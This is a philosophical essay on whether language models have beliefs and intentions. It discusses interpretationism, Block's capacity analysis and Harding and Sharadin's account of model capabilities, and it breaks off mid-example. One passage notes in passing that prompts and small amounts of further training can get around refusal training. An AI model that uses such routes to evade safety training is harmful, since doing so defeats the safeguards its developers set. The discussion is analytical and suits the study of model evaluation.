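Donald Davidson and David Lewis asked what makes one interpretation better than another. Davidson imagined interpreting a speaker whose language nobody has translated. The speaker accepts the sentence "Es regnet" when it is raining nearby and rejects it when it isn't. The natural conclusion is that it means "It is raining", but it could mean "It is dry" if the speaker is always wrong about the weather. To rule this out, the interpreter has to assume that the speaker is mostly right, an assumption that is Davidson's *principle of charity*. As Cappelen and Dever (2025) explain in *Going Whole Hog*, a book about the minds of language models, Davidson thought that error is possible only against a background of widespread success, so nobody could have mostly false beliefs.

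Lewis (1974) started from all the physical facts about a man called Karl and asked how they determine what he believes and wants. Two of his principles are:

- *Charity*: Karl has the beliefs and desires that he ought to have, given the evidence and upbringing he has had.
- *Rationalisation*: Karl has beliefs and desires that give him good reasons for what he does.

Lewis's version of charity allows for more error than Davidson's. If someone has shown Karl a convincing forgery, he ought to believe what it says, and a good interpreter will attribute that false belief to him. Charity can also conflict with the principle that Karl's beliefs and desires should make sense of his behaviour. Suppose he has read the health warnings and smokes anyway. Under charity, an interpreter would attribute to him the belief that smoking is dangerous and the desire to stay well, which together give him a reason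 to stop. The interpreter has to compromise, perhaps by concluding that he wants the next cigarette more.

### Thermostats

The most familiar objection to the intentional stance is that it works on too many things. We can say that a thermostat turns off the boiler because it believes the room has reached the temperature it wants. An electrician once told Dennett that lightning always wants to find the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a worse one. Even a lectern seems to qualify as having beliefs and desires, since it behaves exactly as it would if it believed it stood at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there.

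Dennett excludes the lectern because the intentional stance predicts only that it will stay where it is, which everyone already knew. He accepts that the thermostat has beliefs, but only very limited ones. The same mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to other equipment, so nothing it does justifies attributing beliefs about heat or rooms to it. In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) says that the thermostat believes only that "the something is too something". He follows Dennett's rule of parsimony, under which we should adopt the intentional stance only where it gives predictions that we can't feasibly get from the other stances, and should attribute no richer contents than those predictions need. Applied strictly, the rule might exclude the thermostat altogether, since "it switches the boiler on below 18 degrees"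 already predicts everything it does.

Dennett then imagines engineers giving the thermostat an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear so that people can tell it how cold they are, and enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. It also chooses its own fuel and buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer. With each addition, there are fewer other jobs the device could do without being rebuilt. It gradually becomes more reasonable to say that its states are about heat and about the particular room it is in, though there is no moment at which it suddenly becomes a believer.

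Someone who is sure that a thermostat has no beliefs will object to an account that draws no sharp boundary between systems with beliefs and systems without them. John McCarthy, who attributed beliefs to thermostats, defended the lack of a sharp boundary in *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979). He held that concepts such as belief are meaningful only within approximate theories, and that it is a mistake to demand a definition that covers every possible state of the world. This seems right about borderline cases. A system that can plan, prove theorems and invent games is far from borderline, so doubts about thermostats do little to weaken the thesis that such abilities are enough for some intentional states. A harder case for interpretationists would be a machine that behaved as richly as a person but worked in a trivial way, such as by looking up each response in a table.

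### Two interpretations of the same choices

A second objection is that two interpretations may fit a system's behaviour equally well. Suppose someone offers Ines tickets for free cups of tea tomorrow. A rain ticket pays out only if it rains, and a dry ticket only if it stays dry. An interpreter watches her choose and considers two hypotheses:

- **Tea-in-the-rain:** Ines thinks that rain and dry weather are equally likely. A cup of tea is worth 3 to her on a wet day and 1 on a dry day.
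- **Expects-rain:** Ines thinks that the chance of rain is 3/4. A cup of tea is worth 2 to her whatever the weather.

On either hypothesis, the value of a ticket is the probability that it pays out, times the worth of a cup in that weather, times the number of cups.

| Rain ticket | Dry ticket | Ines takes | Values on tea-in-the-rain | Values on expects-rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cup | 1 cup | rain | ½ × 3 × 1 = 1.5; ½ × 1 × 1 = 0.5 | ¾ × 2 × 1 = 1.5; ¼ × 2 × 1 = 0.5 |
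| 1 cup | 2 cups | rain | 1.5; 1 | 1.5; 1 |
| 1 cup | 4 cups | dry | 1.5; 2 | 1.5; 2 |
| 2 cups | 5 cups | rain | 3; 2.5 | 3; 2.5 |

Both hypotheses make all four choices rational. They also give the same value to every other ticket of this kind, so watching her choose more tickets won't help the interpreter decide between them. The interpreter might instead let her choose between a cup on the next wet day and a cup on the next dry day. If she loves tea in the rain, she will choose the wet day. But she may also choose it if she merely expects rain tomorrow and wants her tea soon.

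Charity can often decide between the two hypotheses. If Ines has just read a forecast that gives an even chance of rain, she ought to believe it, which favours the first hypothesis. The interpreter can also ask her. Dennett borrows a comparison with codebreaking from McCarthy. The longer a coded message is, the less likely two unrelated ways of deciphering it are to both make sense. A person's life is like a very long message, so Dennett thinks the problem is practically negligible for people.

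Davidson thought that where rival interpretations remain, the differences between them are as harmless as those between the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. Water freezes at 32 degrees on one and 0 on the other, and nobody concludes that temperature isn't real. The comparison doesn't fit the two hypotheses about Ines, because they disagree about whether she thinks rain is more likely than not. It would fit if the only difference were that one hypothesis doubled the other's figures for the worth of a cup.

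In *Real Patterns*, Dennett rejects Davidson's comparison for a different reason. He argues that rival interpretations may not even make the same predictions. Brown and Jones agree about most of what a woman called Ella believes and wants, but Brown's interpretation predicts that she will kill herself and Jones's does not. If she does, Brown is right on that occasion. But Jones may have done better on others, such as when Ella ordered the lobster rather than the steak, and each dismisses his own failures as noise. If they do equally well over the long run, Dennett holds that no deeper fact settles which beliefs Ella really has. *Patterns, Noise, and Beliefs* (Brons 2019) uses the same analogy to argue that a belief report only describes a belief and doesn't specify its content, which is too rich for any description to capture.

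This problem affects particular attributions more than the thesis that capable systems have some intentional states. On both hypotheses, Ines has beliefs about the weather and wants tea. The problem matters more to anyone who needs to know what a machine wants, since charity gives less guidance about machines than about people. Dennett lists survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain among the basic desires that people ought to have. An interpreter can work out what a chess program ought to want from its purpose, but it is much less clear what a language model ought to want.

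### An argument from what people observe

Cappelen and Dever argue that language models have minds without relying on any theory of interpretation. The part of their argument that concerns belief and goals runs roughly as follows:

1. Language models such as ChatGPT understand questions, answer them and make suggestions.
2. If something can be relied on to give correct answers to many different questions about a subject, it has knowledge of that subject.
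3. Anything that knows something believes it.
4. Anything that answers questions performs actions, anything that performs actions has intentions, and anything that has intentions has the goal of realising them.
5. So language models have knowledge, beliefs, intentions and goals.

They add further links of the same kind and conclude that language models are "full-blown linguistic and cognitive agents", which can also desire things, make plans and carry them out.

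Cappelen and Dever infer mental states from behaviour, but they reject some readers' view that they are functionalists. A functionalist says that a state is a belief because of the role it plays. They claim only that answering questions is strong evidence of belief. If we see Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, we have good evidence that he is the murderer, even though an innocent man could be standing there. Similarly, they argue, the mere possibility of a mindless thing that answers as a person would doesn't weaken the evidence about actual language models. A critic would have to identify something that minds need and show that language models lack it. Because Cappelen and Dever take no position on what belief consists in, their argument is compatible with almost any theory of belief. For the same reason, it can't show that present abilities *ground* the attribution of beliefs. If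 it succeeds, it shows that language models have beliefs without explaining what makes this true.

Cappelen and Dever support the first premise by arguing that people are excellent at detecting minds. Hardly anyone mistakes a refrigerator for a thinker or a neighbour for a machine, and they would put the success rate well above 99%. The early chatbot ELIZA, which produced canned replies by simple rules, fooled some people at most briefly. But this record comes mainly from easy cases. A birdwatcher who never misidentifies the robins in her garden may still be fooled by a good decoy, and language models could fool people in a similar way because developers train them to continue text that people wrote. Cappelen and Dever reply that people have now talked to these models for far longer than anyone talked to ELIZA. This makes it less likely that the appearance of a mind is a brief illusion, but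 does less to rule out a lasting one.

Another objection is that people who say "ChatGPT answered my question" are speaking loosely. Cappelen and Dever reply that speakers readily take back loose talk. Someone who says her refrigerator is angry with her will admit, if challenged, that it is only broken, but someone who says ChatGPT told her how to get from Heathrow to central London will insist that it did, and may add the details. People can also say that Simon and ChatGPT both answered the question, which would be strange if "answered" were literally true only of Simon. People don't seem to be pretending either, since they don't seem able to stop whenever they like, as children at a pretend tea party can.

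These tests show that people mean what they say, but remarks about a satellite navigation system pass them too. A driver who says that it told him to turn left will stand by the remark, and he can add that his wife told him the same. Few people would conclude that the device has intentions. "Tell" and "answer" seem to have a thin sense, which requires only producing suitable words, and a thick sense, which also requires understanding and meaning them. Everyone can observe that language models answer in the thin sense, but the later premises are plausible only if the models answer in the thick sense.

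A critic may also say that the first premise begs the question, because whether language models understand anything is what is in dispute. Cappelen and Dever accept that good evidence can be useless for persuading a doubter. Even if people have seen the Loch Ness monster, citing the sightings won't convince a sceptic. They reply that they begin with a reaction that almost everyone has before adopting a theory. Biologists found frogs to study long before they had a theory of what makes something a frog, and we find out whether Nora speaks Mandarin by having Mandarin speakers talk to her. This is a fair defence of someone who already believes that ChatGPT understands her, but it gives a doubter little reason to agree, since he accepts that the model produced the words and disputes only that they are an answer.

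The second premise is reasonable for people. Examinations would be pointless if correct answers didn't indicate knowledge. Cappelen and Dever add that if a model could answer without knowing, its successes would look like an unexplained fluke. But a railway timetable knows nothing, and its reliability is not a fluke because someone compiled it carefully. To extend the premise to language models, one has to argue that knowledge explains their answers better than how developers built and trained them, or that the two explanations are compatible. The third premise is the safest. Most philosophers accept that knowledge includes belief, though a few think that a nervous examinee can know a date without believing it.

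The fourth premise supports a weaker conclusion than it seems to. If a model intends to tell someone the capital of Spain, it has the goal of telling them, but it doesn't follow that it wants anything else. The result might be modest even for Frankish, who adopts Dennett's stance in order to be as generous to language models as possible. When he asked ChatGPT 3.5 where the novelist Balzac was married, it named Berdychiv in Ukraine, and when he asked whether Balzac was in Rome on his wedding day, it said no. Frankish argues that nobody could feasibly predict such specific answers without treating the model as having beliefs about what the words mean. But he concludes that language models have only a limited range of mental states and perform just one type of intentional action.

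### Everyday attributions as defeasible evidence

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, also begin with the fact that people readily attribute mental states to language models, but draw a more cautious conclusion. We would take a coherent and interested pen-pal to have a mind after years of exchanging letters, even if we had never met them. They argue that we should treat a machine the same way unless we have a special reason to think appearances are misleading.

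They examine two objections from critics. The first is that models fail when a task changes slightly, like a student who passes his own tutor's arithmetic tests but can only guess on anyone else's. They reply that a failure may have some other cause. Language models have miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry" because software splits the word into chunks such as "str", "aw" and "berry" before the model processes it, which is more like poor eyesight than an inability to count. The second objection is that a model is only predicting the next word. They reply that predicting how "Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" continues may itself take reasoning, and that the firing of a person's neurons doesn't show that the person isn't thinking. They concede that training on human descriptions of experience may fully explain why a model says it has experiences.

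Grzankowski and colleagues defend *modest inflationism*. On this view, everyday attributions count as evidence, which later findings could overturn, but only for states that philosophers can plausibly explain in undemanding terms, such as knowledge, belief and desire. More demanding states, such as consciousness, moral agency, rational deliberation and imaginative creativity, need stronger support. If a model invents a game, the way people describe the model is some evidence that it has beliefs about the rules, but much weaker evidence that it used its imagination. Cappelen and Dever, by contrast, treat every state in their network as one that we may infer from the others.

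On this view, everyday usage matters because it helps determine what mental words apply to. Botanists have concluded that kelp isn't a plant, but they still began with the things that people call plants. One undemanding account of belief is Fodor's, on which a belief is an inner state with a content and the right causes and effects. The argument is that even if this is false or incomplete as an account of human belief, it picks out a simpler kind of mental state, "F-belief", which a language model might have.

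Critics may reply that they dispute whether so simple a state counts as mental. Evidence is also a problem. F-belief doesn't require feelings or self-awareness, but it does require an inner representation that plays the right role, and nobody can observe one by chatting with a model. Everyday attributions would at most give researchers a reason to look inside the model for such representations. Dennett would also expect them to find something to call a representation, but on his account the model's beliefs wouldn't depend on the search, because successful prediction would already have made the attributions true.

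## Capacities, and what a system can do now

Dennett and the dispositionalists start from what a system does or tends to do. This works less well for minds that give few outward signs. A person may hide what she thinks, lose the power to move, or want something she could do nothing to bring about. One response is to ask what a system has the capacity to do, whether or not it tends to do it. The thesis about present abilities also depends on this question, because it concerns what systems *can* do, and "can" has several meanings.

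### Minds without the usual behaviour

Putnam (1965), in *Brains and Behavior*, imagined a community of "super-spartans", adults who have learned to suppress every involuntary sign of pain. They don't wince, scream or sweat, and if they mention their agony at all, they do so in a pleasant voice. A behaviourist might reply that their children still cry, and that this entitles us to say that the species feels pain. So Putnam supposed that after millions of years the children are born speaking the language and sharing the adults' code. Finally he described "super-super-spartans", who no longer even talk about pain and pretend not to know the word. One of them may show nothing to an observer while thinking that she will scream if the pain lasts another minute, and that this would disgrace her family.

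Putnam argued that the story is testable, even though these people behave exactly like people who really feel no pain, because behaviour isn't the only possible evidence. Suppose scientists discovered waves coming from human brains and found a simple way to decode them into the sentences that people were silently thinking. If the same method turned the waves from a super-super-spartan's brain into coherent English complaints about pain, chance could hardly explain it. She might be producing misleading waves to fool the scientists, but if her brain worked just like any other human brain, they would have no reason to think so.

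Putnam concluded that the statement that someone is in pain does not by itself entail any statement about behaviour, even one qualified by "normally" or "probably". The same seems true of belief. A spy may believe for years that her side has lost the war and never let it affect anything she says or does. But such people still have some dispositions. The super-super-spartan is disposed to have certain thoughts, and she would presumably cry out if she gave up the code.

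Some real cases involve paralysis. In 2006 the neuroscientist Adrian Owen and his colleagues scanned the brain of a 23-year-old woman who was still in a vegetative state five months after a severe brain injury. Patients in this state open their eyes but show no sign of awareness. According to the review *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury*, they asked her to imagine playing tennis and then walking through her apartment. Blood flow increased in different brain regions for the two tasks, much as it did in healthy volunteers.

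Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, looked for such responses in a much larger group of 353 adults with disorders of consciousness. Six centres in several countries collected the data between 2006 and 2023. Examiners who did not know the results of the brain recordings tested each patient at the bedside with a standard scale. Within seven days of this test, researchers gave the patient commands such as "imagine playing tennis" or "open and close your hand" and recorded the brain's response. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow, electroencephalography (EEG), which picks up electrical activity through the scalp, or both. A patient had to keep up the task for minutes to count as responding.

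At the bedside, 241 of the patients neither followed commands nor spoke intelligibly. Sixty of them (25%) followed commands in the recordings, including 28 of the 140 whom the examiners had classed as comatose or vegetative. Using both kinds of recording seems to help, since the researchers found a response in 36 of the 79 patients who had both (46%), but in only 24 of the 162 who had one (15%).

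Of the 112 patients who did follow commands or speak at the bedside, only 43 (38%) responded on fMRI or EEG. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a patient can't follow commands, and the figure of 25% may be too low for the patients in the study. It may also not hold for patients elsewhere, because the study used a convenience sample, the long-term patients had all survived and reached a research hospital, and the rate varied between centres from 2% to 45%.

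Imagining tennis on request for several minutes requires understanding the request, remembering it and paying attention. If a patient squeezed a doctor's hand whenever she asked him to, most people would say that he understood her and meant to comply. The brain recordings seem to be equally good evidence that the 60 patients understood and meant to comply. These patients are therefore a problem for any account on which understanding and intention consist in tendencies to visible behaviour, but not for dispositionalists who also count cognitive dispositions.

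### Wanting what one can do nothing about

The philosopher Galen Strawson went further in *Mental Reality* (1994). His Weather Watchers are intelligent creatures, rooted to the surface of their planet, who have beliefs about the local weather and hope for sunshine. They have no limbs, voices or other means of acting and, unlike people paralysed by injury, never had any. Strawson held that they lack even dispositions to behave. If he is right, they are a counterexample to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a simple theory of desire, on which Nora desires tea because she is disposed to get herself some.

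One might reply that the Weather Watchers would act if they could, and that this is enough for them to have the disposition. Milligan (2007), in *Whimsical Desires*, defends Strawson against replies of this kind with a more everyday case. A man's best friend has written a paper arguing that Torter, a strange substance on a distant planet, is H2O. The man has no interest in the planet, but he dearly wants his friend to be right, so he wants Torter to be H2O. He knows that nothing he could do would make it so, but his desire is still real, because he takes his friend's happiness seriously.

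A critic may say that the man would act if he came to believe he could affect the matter. In Milligan's view, this shows only that he is disposed to *acquire* a disposition. Gandhi would have tried to commit murder if he had come to think it desirable and saw an opportunity, but nobody would say he was disposed to murder people. Strawson applied a similar restriction to lifeless things. A pile of chemicals isn't disposed to applaud at the end of an opera merely because it would applaud if someone assembled it into a music lover. Milligan cites Smith's *Galen Strawson and the Weather Watchers* (1998) as treating the distinction between having a disposition and being disposed to acquire one as a quibble in this context. The Gandhi example shows that the distinction matters when people judge character. However, Milligan's argument is only about dispositions to overt action. The man who hopes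 his friend is right would surely be glad to hear that he was, so dispositionalists who count feelings and thoughts can accept the example.

These cases all involve minds that lack some of the expected behaviour, so they refute the claim that a disposition to behave in certain ways is *necessary* for belief, desire or pain. The thesis about present abilities is that certain abilities are *sufficient* for some intentional states, so a creature that has a mind but can do nothing isn't a counterexample. But the cases also show that a system may be able to do far more than it tends to do, and a defender of the thesis needs to account for this difference.

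### Block's repair

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block looked for the best behaviourist definition of intelligence, by which he meant having thought or reason at all, rather than being cleverer than someone else. He began with the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. If being intelligent *is* passing this test, then it makes no sense to ask whether a machine failed for some irrelevant reason, and whether a machine is intelligent depends partly on how gullible the judge is. Block therefore dropped the judge and required that the responses be *sensible*, assuming for the sake of argument that "sensible" could be defined without mentioning thought. The machine must be able to respond sensibly to anything the other person might have typed, as well as to what he did type.

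A definition in terms of dispositions would still wrongly exclude a paralysed person, or a machine that could converse well but believed that it was better off seeming stupid. Block's remedy was to replace "disposition" with "capacity". To a first approximation, he described the difference as follows:

- A *disposition* is a set of conditionals from inputs to outputs: if input *i*₁ occurs, the system produces output *o*₁; if *i*₂ occurs, it produces *o*₂; and so on.
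- A *capacity* is a set of conditionals that also mention internal states: if the system is in state *s*₁ and input *i*₁ occurs, it produces *o*₁; if it is in *s*₂ and *i*₂ occurs, it produces *o*₂; and so on.

Suppose a strong chess player is letting her young son win. When he leaves his queen undefended, she is disposed to overlook it. But she has the capacity to take the queen, because she would do so if she wanted to win and saw the same position. The internal states that affect whether a capacity is exercised include beliefs, desires, and working sense organs and muscles in people, but might include only intact fuses in a machine. Block noted that a behaviourist could describe all these states in physiological or functional terms and so keep mental words out of the definition.

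On the resulting definition, conversational intelligence is "the capacity to produce a sensible sequence of verbal responses" to any sequence of verbal inputs. Block argued that this avoids the standard objections to behaviourism:

- A paralysed person, or a brain that scientists keep alive in a vat, has the capacity to respond sensibly but lacks the means to exercise it.
- An intelligent person who perfectly pretends to be stupid also has the capacity, since she would respond sensibly if she chose to.
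- The other beliefs and desires that Chisholm and Geach pointed to can stop a person from responding sensibly, but they don't destroy her capacity to do so.

A person can pretend perfectly to be in pain, but it is much harder to see how something that doesn't think could keep pretending to think whatever anyone said to it. Block still rejected the definition, because he believed a machine that looked up every answer in a stored list would satisfy it without thinking.

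The definition covers thought in general, but the same method doesn't work for particular beliefs. A man who believes that it is raining can say that it is, take an umbrella and cancel a picnic, but so can a man who believes that it is dry, and he would if he changed his mind or wanted to deceive someone. The two men differ in what they are disposed to do, given what else they believe and want. A system's repertoire, meaning everything it has the capacity to do at a given time, might therefore be enough to show that it has beliefs, but not which ones.

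### Which internal states may vary

If a system's capacities included everything it could do after any internal change we can imagine, every system would have every capacity. Block's example is that surgeons might conceivably have given Jimmy Carter a womb, and then he could have borne children, but it doesn't follow that he had the capacity to bear them. The capacities a person has differ from those he might have had, but Block gave no rule for telling them apart. He thought that when we say someone can do something, we have only a vague idea of the internal and external conditions under which they would do it.

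Strawson's restriction applies to capacities as well as dispositions. A pile of chemicals can't applaud, although someone might conceivably turn it into a person who could. But Milligan also excludes changes in an agent's beliefs about what is desirable and how to bring it about. That would be too strict for capacities, because a person who hides her intelligence will show it only if her view of what is desirable changes. The two philosophers needn't disagree, because they are describing different things. Gandhi presumably had the capacity to kill someone, but he had no disposition to do it.

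A reasonable rule is that a change may switch on an ability the system already has but may not supply the ability. Replacing a blown fuse gets a chess computer working again, but the same fuse would also fix a washing machine, so none of the computer's skill at chess comes from the fuse. Likewise, a drug that reversed a patient's paralysis would not teach her English, so if she then answered questions in English, she must already have known the language. Lessons in Chinese, however, would give her a capacity she previously lacked, because they would provide the knowledge that her answers in Chinese depend on.

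The rule leaves some cases undecided. A speech therapist may help a stroke patient recover words he still knows and relearn words he has lost, and it may be impossible to tell which is happening. The Weather Watchers are also an unclear case. They already have beliefs about the weather, but one that was given a voice would need to learn to control it, and perhaps to speak a language, so its capacity to talk about the weather would be partly new.

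### Four distinctions about "can"

In *On the Soul*, Aristotle distinguished several ways in which a person can know something, using the example of grammar, which for the Greeks included reading and writing. Any human being can know grammar in the sense of being able to learn it, though learning it takes teaching. Someone who has studied it can use it whenever she wishes, if nothing prevents her. Someone who is recognising a letter as an A is using her knowledge. Capacities in Block's sense correspond to the second of these, what someone has already learned. A baby doesn't yet have the capacity to discuss politics, and neither does an untrained neural network, even if both could acquire it.

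It is tempting to think that having learned something consists in some event in the mind. Ludwig Wittgenstein argued against this in *Philosophical Investigations* with the example of a pupil who watches his teacher write 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 and exclaims, "Now I can go on!" He may have thought of the formula *n*² + *n* − 1. He may instead have noticed that the differences are 4, 6, 8 and 10, or he may just have felt sure of himself and written 41. None of these events is necessary, since he could have had one of the others instead. Nor is thinking of the formula sufficient, because he might not know how to apply it. (What makes it true that he has grasped this rule, rather than another that begins with the same numbers, is a further problem.)

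Wittgenstein also asked what we should say if the pupil tries to continue and gets stuck. The pupil may have been wrong to think he could go on, or he may have been able to when he said so and since lost the ability. Wittgenstein answered that we will say different things in different cases. If the pupil had misread the 11 as a 17, he was probably wrong. If a loud noise made him forget the formula, he probably had the ability and lost it. A single failure therefore doesn't establish what someone could do a minute earlier.

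Another distinction is between general and specific abilities. Harding and Sharadin (2024) illustrate it with baseball in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* "Jian can hit a home run" attributes a general ability, which he may have even while asleep. "Jian can hit a home run on the next pitch" attributes a specific ability, which he lacks if he has left his bat at home. The thesis about present abilities is most plausible for general abilities, because people still have beliefs when they fall asleep or put down their tools.

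A *mask* is a condition that stops a disposition from showing itself but leaves the disposition in place. A vase in thick bubble wrap is still fragile, but it won't break if someone drops it. A *fink* is a condition that adds or removes the disposition at the moment of the test. The philosopher C. B. Martin's example is a wire attached to a device that detects when a conductor is about to touch the wire. The device can make a live wire dead just before contact, so that the conductor receives no current, or make a dead wire live, so that it passes the test for being live even though it was dead until then.

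Abilities have masks and finks too. A pianist in handcuffs has a masked ability to play. Suppose a nervous student knows French perfectly well but forgets it all whenever an examiner speaks to her. The examination removes the ability it is meant to detect. Or suppose a tutor whispers the rule for each question to a pupil just as the examiner asks it. The pupil answers correctly, but he couldn't have done so on his own before the tutor whispered the rule. We therefore can't define "she can do it" as "she would do it if someone tested her". Milligan deals with finks by adding "all other things being equal" to his account of dispositions, which gives the right results but leaves open which other things have to be equal.

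### Trying and succeeding

On the traditional conditional analysis of ability, a person can do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. This explains why the mother who lets her son win can still play good chess. Harding and Sharadin adapt the idea to machine-learning models, programs that acquire their abilities by training on data. They argue that a good account of what a model can do has to handle reliability, the difference between competence and performance, and success by coincidence. They introduce all three with the example of Kevin, who is trying to tell Ming vases from forgeries.

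If Kevin correctly identifies a single forgery, he may have been lucky, so we need to know whether he succeeds across a range of vases. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every word fragment of its output at random. It has some chance of producing a proof of any provable theorem that fits in its output, but it would be absurd to say that it can prove theorems. How reliable a system must be depends on the ability. Someone who can add two-digit numbers seldom gets the answer wrong, but a batter can have the ability to hit home runs and still fail on most attempts.

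Kevin may also do badly because he is distracted or the light is poor. The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished *competence*, the underlying ability, from *performance*, what a person does with it on a given occasion. Kevin's competence is the same in a dark room, although his performance is worse. A language model's performance also depends heavily on its circumstances. It often does better if the prompt includes a few solved examples or a request to reason step by step, even though the network is the same.

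One might therefore say a model can do something if there are *some* conditions in which it reliably succeeds. Harding and Sharadin think most machine-learning researchers understand ability this way, but that it counts success by coincidence as ability. Kevin might have memorised which vases in the test are forgeries, or he might just be picking out the most worn vases, which happen to be the forgeries. Similarly, suppose someone types "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" and the model replies "57". The answer is correct, but it is no evidence that the model can add, because the model could give it by following the instruction and ignoring the sum. The same is true if the instruction is to output a random number between 50 and 60 and the model happens to choose 57.

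This problem has arisen in real evaluations. One common test is whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. The early language model BERT did well on standard versions, but researchers found that it relied largely on crude shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion whose words mostly appeared in the premise. A system that used this shortcut would infer "the doctor paid the actor" from "the actor paid the doctor". BERT did worse when the researchers wrote examples on which the shortcuts gave wrong answers. GPT-4, a later model, had memorised much of a dataset that researchers used to test whether models could tell causes from effects.

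Harding and Sharadin's solution is to add trying to the definition:

A model can do X if and only if there are background conditions in which, across a range of suitable tasks, it reliably succeeds at X when the best explanation of its output is that it was directed at doing X.

They count a model as "trying" to do X whenever its output has this explanation, and they propose a test for it. The output should change when the task changes in a way that matters to X, and stay the same otherwise. If a model answers "57" to "What is 23 + 34?" because it is adding, then replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, and replacing "23 + 34" with "the sum of 23 and 34" should not. The model instructed to output 57 fails because it will still answer "57" to 24 + 34. The model that chooses a random number fails because its answer may change when only the wording does.

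An evaluator then discards the outputs where the model wasn't trying, checks how often it succeeds on the rest, and repeats this under several sets of conditions. If the model reliably succeeds under any of them, it has the ability. Harding and Sharadin advise caution if very few outputs remain, since a few attempts are little evidence either way.

The test has limits. For a task such as translation, almost any change to the wording matters, so there may be no irrelevant changes to make. The test also can't distinguish between two abilities that would always produce the same behaviour, as understanding a text and merely tracking which words tend to occur together might. In such cases, Harding and Sharadin suggest that researchers may have to look inside the model to find out what its output was directed at.

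The appeal to trying would also make the thesis about present abilities circular if trying required an intention, because we would have to know that a system has intentions before we could credit it with the ability that is supposed to ground them. Harding and Sharadin avoid this circle because they need only a thin notion of trying. A pocket calculator passes their test for addition, since its answer depends on the numbers and not on how quickly the user enters them, but few people would say that it intends to add. Having just any ability is therefore not enough for having intentions, and a defender of the thesis has to show that abilities such as planning are special.

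A further difficulty is that someone terrified of spiders might pick one up if she tried, yet be unable to try. The simple conditional can also be false of someone who has the ability. A woman may freeze whenever she tries to dance, but dance well if she just tries to keep time with the music. Harding and Sharadin mention an amendment that deals with both cases. Under it, someone can do X if some action is practically available to her such that, if she tried to do *that*, she would typically do X. Keeping time is available to the dancer, but nothing that would lead to picking up the spider is available to the woman with the phobia. For a language model, they suggest measuring how available an action is by the probability that the model produces some text that performs it.

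### One model, four changes

To decide what a system can do now, we also need to know which parts belong to the system. The core of a language model is a function that takes a list of word fragments and scores each fragment that might come next. Other software splits the user's text into fragments and uses the scores to choose the next one. A commercial service may add hidden instructions, filters and connections to other programs. Harding and Sharadin identify the model with the core function and treat everything else as background conditions, like the lighting in Kevin's room. They admit that this is largely a convention. In general, they hold that anything evaluators always keep the same may as well count as part of the model.

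A model might get most answers wrong when users ask it to multiply two four-digit numbers. A user could change the prompt, or a developer could add tools, train the model further or block its output.

If the user adds "work it out step by step" to a multiplication prompt and the model now gets nearly every answer right, the new prompt has revealed an ability. The added words are the same for every pair of numbers and contain no information about how to multiply. In Harding and Sharadin's terms, the model was already trying to multiply, and asking for steps makes it more likely to succeed. Solved examples can help in another way, by showing the model which task to attempt.

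If the prompt contained the answer to a multiplication problem, a correct response would show only that the model can copy. The case is harder if the prompt contains a full explanation of long multiplication and the model can't multiply without it. Harding and Sharadin's definition allows any background conditions in which the model tries, so it seems to imply that the model could multiply all along. That is too generous, because by the same standard anyone who can follow a recipe can already cook every dish in every cookbook. It would be better to say that the model was able to learn from an explanation, and that it can multiply only while the explanation remains in the prompt.

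**Added tools.** Suppose the developer connects the model to a calculator. If the model sends the right numbers and reports the results, this reveals that it can use a calculator. The ability to multiply large numbers reliably is new, and it belongs to the model and the calculator together. Block makes a related point about a two-way radio. The radio gives sensible replies to whatever someone says into it, but the capacity to think of those replies belongs to the person at the other end.

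Harding and Sharadin hold that if the software around a model becomes complex enough, it is appropriate to treat the result as a new model. For example, the agent that planned a Valentine's Day party in a simulated village relied on a written memory outside its language model, so the ability to carry out a plan over many steps belonged to the whole program. If that ability is a reason to attribute a goal, it is a reason to attribute the goal to the program, and not necessarily to the language model inside it.

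Further training changes the central function, so on Harding and Sharadin's view it produces a different model. If the developer trains a model on millions of worked multiplications and the result multiplies well, the training has created the ability. The original model was only capable of learning to multiply, like Aristotle's human being who hasn't yet studied grammar.

But suppose twenty examples are enough, and the model then correctly multiplies numbers that appeared in none of them. So few examples are more likely to have shown the model how to lay out its answers than to have taught it multiplication from scratch. Harding and Sharadin accept that success after very little training is indirect evidence that the model already had the ability, and they suggest that the amount of computation needed might measure how hard the ability was to bring out.

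Training can also hide an ability. Developers often train models to refuse harmful requests, such as those for hate speech, by rewarding the responses that people prefer. Harding and Sharadin argue that this usually makes a model less likely to try without making it less likely to succeed if it does try. Their evidence is that clever prompts can get around the refusals and that a little more training can undo them. If the training worked so well that no prompt could get the model to try, they think we would probably want to say the ability was gone. The model would then be like the woman who can't bring herself to touch a spider.

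**A blocked output.** Finally, suppose the developer installs a filter that deletes every number with more than six digits before the user sees it. The model still calculates the products, so its general ability is intact but masked. The service as a whole, model and filter together, can't give a user the product of 4,212 and 5,301. Removing the filter would reveal an ability the model had all along. The patients in Bodien and colleagues' study were in a similar position, except that nobody could remove what was blocking them. The researchers instead used a scanner to detect responses from patients who already understood the word "tennis".

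## Planning, searching for proofs and designing games

A calculator's ability to add doesn't ground the attribution of intentions. If planning, proving and game design do, they must differ from adding in some relevant way. Using these words for what a system does is not enough to show such a difference, because each word applies to very different systems. For example, both a short computer program and a military general can plan.

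### Planning

Suppose a program has to measure out one litre of water with two unmarked jugs, one holding three litres and the other five. It may fill a jug, empty it, or pour one into the other until the first is empty or the second is full. The program describes each state by two numbers, the litres in the small jug and in the large one. It starts at (0, 0), and its goal is any state with one litre in the small jug. It lists every state it could reach in one move, then every new state it could reach in two, and so on.

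| Moves | New states |
|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) |
| 1 | (3, 0), (0, 5) |
| 2 | (0, 3), (3, 5), (3, 2) |
| 3 | (3, 3), (0, 2) |
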